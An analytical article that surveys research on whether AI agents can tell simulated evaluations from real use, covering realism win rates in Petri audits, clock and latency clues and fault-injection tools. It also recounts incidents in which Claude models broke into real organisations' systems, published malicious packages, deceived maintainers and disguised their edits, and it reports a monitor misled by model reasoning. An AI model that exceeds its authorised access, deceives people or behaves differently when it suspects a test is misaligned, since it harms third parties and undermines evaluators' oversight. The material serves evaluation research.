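About 85% of the relevant sentences from the 38 agents in the last column were about a clock that moved forward with each tool call. One GLM agent worked out how many times it would have to check before four minutes had passed: "Polls advance time ~5s each... 4 minutes = ~48 polls." The GLM agents rarely went on to suspect a test, so in practice an agent can recognize a simulated clock without concluding that it is being evaluated.

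Six of the nine Qwen agents that suspected a test did so only because they attributed a strange message or timestamp to the simulation.

These counts depend heavily on what the judge accepts as awareness. It first flagged 3,768 sentences as possible awareness, but 62% of them correctly described the agent's situation within the simulated world. For example, an agent that wrote "I'm event-driven" was right, because the software started it whenever a new message arrived. A simple keyword search could easily have counted such remarks as suspicion.

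### One study's repair is the other's clue

Habdank made the habitat's clock advance with each tool call because a frozen clock looked artificial. But agents in Taraz and colleagues' office noticed that its clock advanced in the same way. The fix therefore prevents two readings from showing the same time, but introduces a pattern that an agent can find by reading the clock repeatedly.

On a live system, the time between two clock readings depends on how much the model writes and how long the tool takes. If each interval were equally likely to be any of ten whole-second values, four in a row would match by chance once in 1,000 cases. If the clock always moves five seconds per call, the intervals always match. A clock that moves only when the agent calls a tool also shows no extra time after the agent has written several pages of reasoning. An agent that polls a live service from a script with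 a five-second pause would see regular intervals too, but it would know about the pause.

It isn't clear whether agents in the habitat noticed its new clock. Habdank doesn't report the size of the steps, and those agents had less reason to watch individual seconds than agents waiting for a 10:00 deadline. The two studies also used different models.

Cheng and colleagues generated TicToc's timestamps more carefully. They drew a reading, writing and generation speed for each conversation, made the delays depend on word count, and added random variation to avoid artificial regularity. An evaluator could run a simulated clock the same way. A real-time clock would be even more convincing, but every run would then need 30 minutes to cover the last half hour before the office's deadline.

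### Whether noticing changed what agents did

Later in the habitat experiment, the agents received outside messages meant to persuade them to endanger the crew. Agents that had recognized the simulation did not reliably act more safely. When the prompt described the source of the messages as trusted, all six Grok 4.7 agents switched off life support, five of them after calling the setting a simulation. When the prompt described the source as a peer without authority, none of the six switched off life support, and five of them had also called the setting a simulation. The description of the source seems to have mattered far more than whether the agents believed the setting was real.

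Recognising the test may still have affected the agents' behaviour. Nearly all of these Grok 4.7 agents mentioned a simulation, which left very few that didn't for comparison, and an agent can act on a suspicion that it doesn't write down. Habdank notes that GPT-6's much safer behaviour might partly reflect recognition of the test, but without any reasoning from GPT-5.6, the two generations can't be compared on this.

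Taraz and colleagues could make a better comparison. Two agents in each run had a private reason for avoiding a task and were pressed to explain themselves. Of the 41 that suspected a test, 34 (83%) gave a false or misleading reason, compared with 66 of the 89 (74%) that showed no awareness of a test or simulation. Of the ten that noticed only the simulation, seven gave a false or misleading reason. Most of the small gap comes from the two DeepSeek models, which supplied 31 of the 41 suspicious agents and misled others at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

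## What gives test transcripts away to a judge

In the simulated habitat and office, researchers could count only the suspicions that agents wrote down. Researchers can also find out how recognisable a test is by showing a language model one transcript from the test and one from real use, and asking which is which. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied this method to audits of coding agents.

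The audits ran in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario, such as a programming task with a temptation to cheat. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent reads first), defines the tools and plays the user. When the agent under audit, called the target, uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, such as the contents of a file or the list of files in a folder. Every tool in a standard Petri audit is therefore LLM-simulated.

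### How the realism win rate works

Kissane and colleagues measure an audit's realism in four steps:

1. Collect N transcripts of real use.
2. Give a judge, which is another language model, the audit transcript and one of the real ones. The prompt explains that one comes from a synthetic test and the other from a real user, and asks the judge to rank them by realism.
3. Repeat this with each of the other real transcripts.
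4. Divide the number of times the judge ranked the audit as more realistic by N.

The result, the realism win rate, would be about 50% if the judge could only guess and 0% if it always recognised the audit.

Earlier studies often counted how many targets mentioned being tested, but a target can recognise a test without saying so. Others showed a model a single transcript and asked how real it seemed. Kissane and colleagues tried this with a scale from 0 to 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests. Its scores also clustered around a few values, which made small improvements in realism hard to detect. A judge shown two transcripts has to choose between them, so a general tendency to suspect tests cancels out if it applies equally to both.

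They also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts. This was expensive because coding transcripts are long, and the judge could succeed by picking the odd one out. In some chat audits, the judge pointed out that the audit was much longer than the real conversations, but length is weak evidence about realism in general.

An agent at work has no second transcript to compare with its own. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much harder that makes the task. Suppose the judge perceives each transcript's realism as a number, and the numbers for audits and real sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. Given equal numbers of both kinds, the judge could then classify single transcripts correctly about 88% of the time at a win rate of 4.6%, and about 62% of the time at a win rate of 32.8%. Both figures assume that the judge uses the best cutoff between the two kinds, which Sonnet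 4.5's ratings of real sessions make doubtful.

### Real prompts and code instead of invented ones

The main experiment used five debugging scenarios, each with a different kind of software, such as a plotting library or a database tool. The code had a bug and a failing test, but the test also contained a condition that no fix to the code could satisfy. The user asked the target not to change the tests. A target that changed one anyway was reward hacking, which means achieving the measured goal without doing the work it is meant to measure.

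Kissane and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. They compared each of the 50 audits in each condition with 25 real sessions from Kissane's use of Claude Code. The average win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

Some of the code matched the scenarios closely. For the plotting scenario, the folder had a real bug from Matplotlib, a popular plotting library. When the code was less relevant, the audits were only slightly less realistic, but the auditor more often ignored the folder and invented a codebase. Source code played much the same role in Zhang's study of microservices, where it also made a language model's simulated responses more accurate.

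### Too clean or inconsistent

Kissane and colleagues read the judge's reasoning for one reward-hacking scenario to find out what gave the audits away. They selected four features the judge mentioned and had another model check how often the judge cited each one when it correctly identified the audit.

| Reason for suspecting the audit | With real resources, the judge cited it |
|---|---|
| The transcript is "too clean" | Much less often |
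| The user behaves unrealistically | Less often |
| The pressure on the target seems artificial | Less often |
| Tool results contradict each other | Slightly more often |

An invented project probably seems too clean because the auditor writes only what the task needs, such as three short files and one bug. A real project has old configuration files, unrelated warnings and half-finished features. Many of the bugs in the hand-written office mocks described earlier likewise made them more regular than the real services.

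Kissane and colleagues suggest that contradictions increased because the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of. Suppose the target reads an 800-line file, adds three lines near the top and runs the tests. In the error report, every line number below the edit must now be three higher. Actually running the code would produce the right numbers automatically, but the auditor has to work them out. If the target then searches the file, the results must also match the edited version.

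The number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the amount of detail. Ten statements about a project form 45 pairs, and 100 statements form 4,950. Most pairs are unrelated, but the auditor has to avoid contradictions in the rest. Real code may also make mistakes easier to recognise, because a model trained on Matplotlib's code might identify an error message as one the library would never produce.

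The increase doesn't necessarily mean that contradictions exposed more audits overall, because the analysis includes only audits that the judge recognised. In the main experiment, the judge was correct in 95.4% of comparisons before and 67.2% afterwards. If, hypothetically, it cited contradictions in 20% of its correct answers before and 25% afterwards, the share of all comparisons in which it was correct and cited contradictions would have fallen from 19% to 17%. The judge's explanations may also leave out what really led to its choice.

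### When the task gives the test away

Realistic tools help little if the situation seems staged. In another scenario, the target learns that a newer model will soon replace it and that it can access the script that will shut it down. Even with real resources, the win rate was close to 0% against a mixture of coding sessions and unusual or harmful chats. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the scenario around a long machine-learning project, with the shutdown notice appearing at the end of an ordinary tool result. The rewrite alone raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real resources raised it only to 19.3%.

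Some real conversations look staged too. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to rank coding sessions as the most realistic and harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as the least. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A low win rate may therefore reflect a judge's bias about what real users ask for, rather than any fault in the simulated tools.

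Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, separated the two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They collected transcripts of Claude Code sessions from others at the institute, had a language model summarise the tasks, and reran them in a version of Petri with prompts and tools modelled on Claude Code.

On these ordinary tasks, most of the models picked out the simulated session less than half the time. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But in the same simulated environment, the models could still recognise scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research as tests. Their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. Connecting these scenarios to real services would probably not have fooled them.

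### Better simulations and better judges

Newer models may be harder to fool than the 2025 models that gave near-chance results. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making Petri more realistic, and used each target model as its own judge.

In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor writes several versions of each action. A copy of the target criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The second method runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are genuine, but the auditor still supplies the tool results.

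| Target and judge | Standard Petri, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding only | In a real harness, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods raised the win rate for every model in the table, but the harness's effect was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised over 90% of the audits.

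Many of these scenarios were suspicious in themselves, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions. Each model then compared the audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate, and combining them didn't help. Since the task was the same, the environment must have given many of these audits away. AISI's earlier result was much closer to chance, perhaps because its models were older. Comparing an audit with the session it came from may also make the audit's faults easier to find.

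Simulations can be much harder to tell from real sessions when the simulator has more of the original session. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulator for coding agents based on 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A new model takes over a real session at its last turn, and another model simulates its tool calls. The simulator has the original version of that turn, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their responses, and read-only connections to other sources. With this information, the simulator's win rate against a model trying to tell simulated from real sessions rose from 11.6% to 49.5%.

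The simulator can return the recorded output whenever the new model repeats a command from the original session, so it is partly a replay. OpenAI lists transient failures as one reason agents' sessions are hard to reproduce, and the recording contains only the failures that affected the original commands.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, also began with real sessions. They cut public coding transcripts partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges with the target. The win rate for 90 such audits was 42%, compared with 29% for audits the auditor built from scratch. The original sessions scored only 43% against other real sessions, so 43% is a better benchmark than 50%. However, each transcript began with genuine text, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a relatively cheap model. A stronger judge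 might have found more differences in the continuations.

In one audit, the auditor made up a hash, a string that identifies an exact version of some data, and the model Kimi K3 remarked that it looked like a "fake mocked value". But the targets expressed uncertainty about being in a test in only 5 of 900 audits, and they never claimed outright that they were in one. The check that found these 5 cases also flagged 1 of 100 real sessions.

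### Delays that never reach the transcript

Like most agents, the judge reads only text, so the realism win rate doesn't reflect differences in response time, or in headers and connection errors that the harness removes. A transcript may contain durations, such as a test program's report that it finished in 0.34 seconds, but in a Petri audit the auditor invents those too, so the judge can check only whether they are plausible.

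The target in a standard Petri audit can't measure the delay either, because the auditor also makes up the output of any command that reads the clock. But if an evaluator gives an agent a real command line and simulates only a web service, the agent can time its own requests and might recognise a simulation whose transcript would fool any judge. A win rate near 50% therefore doesn't show that an agent with a working clock would be fooled.

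### Whether realism changed behaviour

More realistic audits matter most if targets behave differently in them. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. The older Sonnet 3.7 tampered slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

Fifty audits per condition can reveal only large effects. If about half the targets cheated, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions would be roughly 20 percentage points. The judge also still recognised two thirds of the improved audits as audits. If Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it, these audits may not have been realistic enough to show that difference.

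In Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, a score for concerning behaviour rose with critique refinement for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. But critique refinement also made the harmful requests less obvious and more gradual, and the audits longer. Sonnet 4.6 often refused a blunt request but went along with the same kind of harm when it was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could reach no human, and the realistic audits no longer created that situation. The score changes therefore don't show how either model would respond to the same request if only the tools were more convincing.

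Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, an audit system for Google's Gemini agents. Measured sabotage in Gram fell to almost zero after its developers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave, so either change could be responsible.

OpenAI's simulation keeps the situation much closer to the original. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of several kinds of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. This is better evidence that simulated tools don't have to distort behaviour, at least when the simulator has the original code and recorded responses. It doesn't show what happens when a simulator has to invent most of its answers.

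*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared simulated and real tools in a small pilot. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including a web search and a Python interpreter. Gurram counted cases of fabricated tool use, defined as a confident answer given without a single successful tool call.

This happened in 13.8% of the 320 runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of those with real tools. Gurram had decided in advance to call the two conditions equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference was entirely within 10 percentage points of zero. The interval ran from −5.3 to +0.6, so the pooled results met this criterion. However, the margin is wide for such a rare behaviour, since an increase from 13.8% to 23% would also have been within it.

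GPT-4.1 did not pass on its own. Its rate of fabricated tool use was 8.8 percentage points lower with real tools (confidence interval −15.7 to −2.1). On nine tasks it fabricated tool use only with the simulated tools, and on two only with the real ones. An exact test of that split gives p ≈ 0.07, and the pilot included four models, so the difference could easily be chance.

In 33 of the 320 pairs, the model fabricated tool use in one run but not the other. In 23 of these, the two runs differed in whether the model decided to call a tool, before any tool had returned anything, so the realism of the responses can't have caused the difference. Gurram attributes these differences to ordinary variation between runs. Only one pair differed in how a call executed.

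Most of the models that fabricated an answer had received no response at all, so fabricated tool use is a poor measure of how agents react to realistic responses. Comparing what agents do after a successful call would be more informative.

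## Live systems that Claude models took for a simulation

An agent can also mistake a live service for a mock. Researchers can't easily study this on purpose because the experiment would put real systems at risk, but several cases occurred by accident in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

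The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, on a made-up company's machine. The prompt told each model that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The intended targets were simulated, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left an internet connection open.

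In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and added a fourth incident, from January. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described the system it attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Simulated |
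| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems while looking for its target | Simulated, and real at the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with almost the same name as the fictional one and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

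Most of the evidence about what these models were thinking comes from Anthropic, the company that made them. In July, Anthropic said that it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week, but it released the transcript about six weeks later, with the September analysis. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but METR does not seem to have published its findings by early November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed a different Anthropic document and relied on that document alone. METR's November report on Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

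### The date and the certificates

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It planned to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. When it encountered the registry's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but decided that the internet was probably simulated. Its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for the sites it visited and that the clocks showed the year 2026.

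Mythos 5 was wrong to treat the date as evidence of a simulation. People use a language model for months or years after its training data ends, so every live clock it reads will show a date later than that data. A mock that uses its machine's clock shows the same date, while a replay may show an old one. Suppose, for illustration, that live services always show the current date and stand-ins show it 80% of the time. Seeing the current date would then favour a live service by 1.25 to 1.

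Anthropic later found the same mistake in tests designed to provoke biased reasoning. One model assumed that no time had passed since its training data ended and wrote, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025."

An unfamiliar certificate authority is only slightly better evidence of a simulation. Certificate authorities confirm that a server belongs to the site named in its certificate. New authorities appear and existing ones replace their signing certificates, so a model will see names on live sites that were not in its training data. Both clues also result from the time that has passed since training, so a model that allows for that time should discount both.

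A strange certificate authority could also come from an evaluator's proxy, which presents its own certificate, but the service behind the proxy may still be live. When Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from this point and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 2% or less.

### An account that was hard to open

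Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an e-mail address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried several ways to get the money, but all of them failed. Eventually it found a free e-mail provider that PyPI had not blocked.

Live services use these obstacles to limit abuse by spammers and automated clients. In a simulation, the author has to program each one, and might well add a difficult login page but has little reason to rebuild the phone checks of several e-mail providers. If 90% of live registries and 5% of simulated ones obstructed automated sign-ups in this way, an agent would be 18 times as likely to meet the obstacles in a live registry as in a simulated one. Each further obstacle is weaker evidence, because an author who simulated the first is more likely to have simulated the others.

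The 15 systems that installed the package were another clue. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. An exercise about one fictional company needs only that company's machine to install the package, but Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors. In July, Anthropic wrote that a human participant who had to go to the same lengths as the model would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

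For the September analysis, the researchers showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only three results (about 1%) that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

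The model could therefore recognise the signs, but the comparison is not quite fair because the copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet.

### How much a prompt should count

A statement in the prompt is also evidence, and a reliable one should outweigh a few odd observations. Suppose that prompts ruling out internet access are right 999 times in 1,000. By the likelihood-ratio calculation used earlier, a clue that favours a live service by 20 to 1 raises the probability that the service is live from 0.1% to only 2%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. Without the prompt's statement, a model that started at even odds would reach 95% after the first clue.

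A copy that sees one tool result and a model in the middle of the exercise can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions. The prompt may change the conclusion, but it should not change whether a clue is evidence for a live system or for a simulation. A careful model would have written that the sign-up protection looked real but that a simulation was still more likely, and would have remembered that clue when the next one came. Mythos 5 mostly described such clues as features of the simulation, so they did not accumulate as evidence that the system was live.

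It could do this because an elaborate enough simulation can explain anything, but such simulations are rare. The table divides "simulation" into two kinds, again with invented numbers. The observations are the working websites, sign-up checks and unexpected installations taken together.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of these observations | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
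| Ordinary mock services | 99.89% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| A replica of the whole internet | 0.01% | Certain | 9% |
| The live internet | 0.1% | Certain | 91% |

The prompt made a simulation very likely at first, but nearly all of that probability was for ordinary mocks, which the observations ruled out. Mythos 5 seems to have then applied the same confidence to the possibility of a replica, calling what it found "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

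A replica may be more likely than assumed in the table. A language model can invent web pages on demand, and Anthropic notes that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details. But even if a replica and an open connection were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the live internet would be about 50%, which is much too high to justify publishing malicious software.

Training may also have made models too ready to suspect a simulation. Many of the environments Anthropic trains Claude in are simulated, so a model that suspects this during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this suspicion to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card.

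Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a prompt claims that there is no internet, a model that reaches a website can infer that the site is fake, but an instruction not to use the internet gives the model a reason to stop whether or not the site is real.

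But an instruction can become less effective during a long run. The researchers inserted a reminder to contact only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

### A reply in 0.155 seconds

The internal research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while searching for it, the model reached the open internet. It then spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real.

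One of the model's tests compared the fingerprint of a certificate authority on its machine's trusted list with the published fingerprint, and they matched exactly. This was a much better test than checking whether the authority's name looked familiar. A simulation can copy an authority's public certificate but can't sign new certificates without the authority's private key, so a site with a valid certificate from that authority is very probably genuine.

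However, the model noted that a well-known public storage folder was missing. A request that had worked earlier also returned a 404 (Not Found) after 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a reply that had to come through a proxy.

That response time is ordinary. The hypothetical live service described earlier, with a median of 200 ms, would respond in 155 ms or less on 36% of calls. In that time, light in optical fibre can travel to a server 15,000 kilometres away and back, including any detour through a proxy. The 404 is also weak evidence, because people move and delete things on live services. The model had a clock, which most agents lack, but its estimate of a normal delay was wrong.

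The model decided that it was inside a sealed, future-dated copy of the internet. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulated one, while separate copies of the model that saw each item alone classed 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

Much later, the model noticed that a machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models respond better, but in the September replays the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one or made other details look fake, it never stopped.

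It would have helped to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. When the researchers added this instruction in replays from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time.

### Real, but supposedly part of the exercise

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system, and it carried on. When the researchers interrupted one of the runs with questions, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had permission to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

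Adding a registration record that showed the company was real and several years old made little difference. The model interacted with the site in 67% of replays with the record, compared with 69% of the original replays. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of those replays involved only reading. An explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 needed to establish who had given it permission, but that question came up in only 1.5% of replays.

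In 87% of its reasoning passages, the early Opus 4.6 similarly treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated. One of its clues was that all the machines in a network had started at the same time, which suggested a freshly installed test but would also happen if a company restarted its servers together.

### Runs with the internet switched on deliberately

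Mythos 5 behaved similarly when evaluators had deliberately opened the internet connection, so a mistaken statement about internet access can't be the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

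AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents thought they were in a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent correctly concluding, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But the agent apparently still thought the developers it was deceiving were part of the scenario. A model can therefore recognize that a service is real but still mistake its users for simulated ones.

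When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It would have had to deceive people to succeed whether it thought they were real or characters in an exercise, so the edits don't show which it believed.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected to the test. Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

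This is worse than what Anthropic found in September with the PyPI run. In those replays, a one-line statement that a host was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package as planned, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The two sets of replays started from different runs, and the model may have been more committed to its plan in one than in the other.

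### Whether the belief caused the behaviour

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. The models had been told that there was no internet, so they treated real systems as simulated, "arguably reasonably". If that belief were the only cause, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped the models.

The September experiments tested this at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With signs of a real system added, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that the company had inferred too much about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

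The model's answers also changed in ways that the evidence does not explain. Shortly after choosing its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online, although the evidence of a real internet had grown. The share then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript to save space. The internet had not changed, but the model had lost much of the text in which it had argued that everything was simulated.

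The internal research model's belief that it was in a simulation does seem to have affected its behavior. It stopped in every replay when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence said the internet was simulated. This probably overstates the effect of ordinary evidence, because a model may trust a sentence in its own reasoning more than the same information from outside.

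A Google DeepMind team reported on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test depends on the kind of test it suspects. The team ran Gemini through three sets of contrived scenarios, such as one in which it could blackmail an employee to avoid deletion, and had another language model read its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but more often than it did overall when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation.

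Capture-the-flag exercises fit the puzzle description exactly, and Gemini often used that name for scenarios that had nothing to do with hacking. But the DeepMind team found only an association, so a model already inclined to go ahead might call the situation a puzzle to justify doing so. The team doubts this because most such tests score a model's actions, not its reasons.

Anthropic found a similar association when it rebuilt the exercise with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it had described the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The rates of severe harm for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These two models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to cause severe harm. Models that concluded they were in a simulation were right this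 time, so the rates may not carry over to live systems.

Mythos 5's explanation also convinced a monitor that Anthropic tested on the PyPI run. The monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the messages, tool calls and results.

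## Faults and delays that evaluators inject

The sign-up checks and failed requests that Mythos 5 met came from live services, so the evaluators didn't have to create them. Mocks and replays are normally fast and reliable, so an evaluator who wants faults or delays has to add them. Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it long before AI agents existed because a live system can take months to fail in the way they want to test.

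Evaluators can inject faults at several points. A mocking tool can delay or break its own responses, and a proxy can do the same to a real tool's responses. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between cooperating agents, mentions network emulators such as NetEm, which drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic. AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool for agents, alters the language model's responses.

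### Delay settings in mocking tools

The replay tool WireMock can add the same delay to every response, pick a delay at random between two limits, or draw one from a lognormal distribution with a given median and σ. HoverFly also has fixed and lognormal delays, but for the lognormal its users enter the median and the mean instead of the median and σ. These two values determine σ, because the mean divided by the median is e^(σ²/2).

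The table compares three settings with the same median, using the earlier σ of 0.72 for the lognormal one.

| Setting | Median | 99th percentile | Chance that ten calls all take under 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms | 100% |
| Uniform, 100 to 300 ms | 200 ms | 298 ms | 100% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.72 | 200 ms | 1,067 ms | 3% |

If the live service's delays follow the lognormal curve, ten calls that all take under 300 ms are about 30 times as likely from a mock with the uniform setting as from the live service. The lognormal setting removes this difference, but it still draws each delay independently.

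WireMock can also return nothing, send random data or reset the connection. These settings imitate failures without a status code.

### A proxy that breaks real tools

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, present MCP-Injector, a proxy between an agent and real MCP servers. It works without changes to the agent or the servers. Each tool call passes through four stages:

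1. **Observe.** The proxy reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. **Decide.** It selects a fault from a profile, which is a list of faults with their probabilities, unless an earlier fault is still in force. An evaluator can repeat the random choices by using the same seed (the starting value for the random number generator), provided the agent makes the same calls.
3. **Act.** It forwards the call to the real server and alters or delays the result if the fault requires it. For an error message or a dropped call, it doesn't contact the server at all.
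4. **Record.** It writes the call and any fault to a log.

There are six kinds of fault, which the paper calls operators, and a seventh setting that passes everything through unchanged. The table's last column gives each operator's share of the profile.

| Operator | What the proxy does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
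| Silent drop | Never responds | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Each operator can follow one of three schedules. A permanent fault affects every call from then on, while a transient fault affects one call. An intermittent fault lasts 4.3 calls on average, and each of those calls fails with a set probability.

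MCP-Injector also marks its altered responses with a header, so logging software can separate injected faults from real ones. An agent that could print this header would know that someone had tampered with the response. Most harnesses remove headers, so the model would probably never see it.

### Where the shares come from

In September 2025, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 public code repositories for MCP servers. They gathered up to 200 recent discussion threads from each, including bug reports and proposed code changes. After filtering, they had 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o classified by failure type and persistence. Most (42,411) described no failure. Excluding those and the unclear cases left 13,824 threads, of which 91.3% described permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent faults and 0.75% transient faults.

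These shares of reported failures don't show how often tools fail in use. A user whose request times out once will usually try again and forget about it. A user whose tool fails every time has a reason to file a report and can give the developer steps to reproduce the problem. Suppose, using invented rates, that users report one in 10 permanent faults and one in 10,000 transient faults. The 12,616 permanent and 104 transient reports would then represent about 126,000 permanent and 1,040,000 transient faults, making transient faults about eight times as common.

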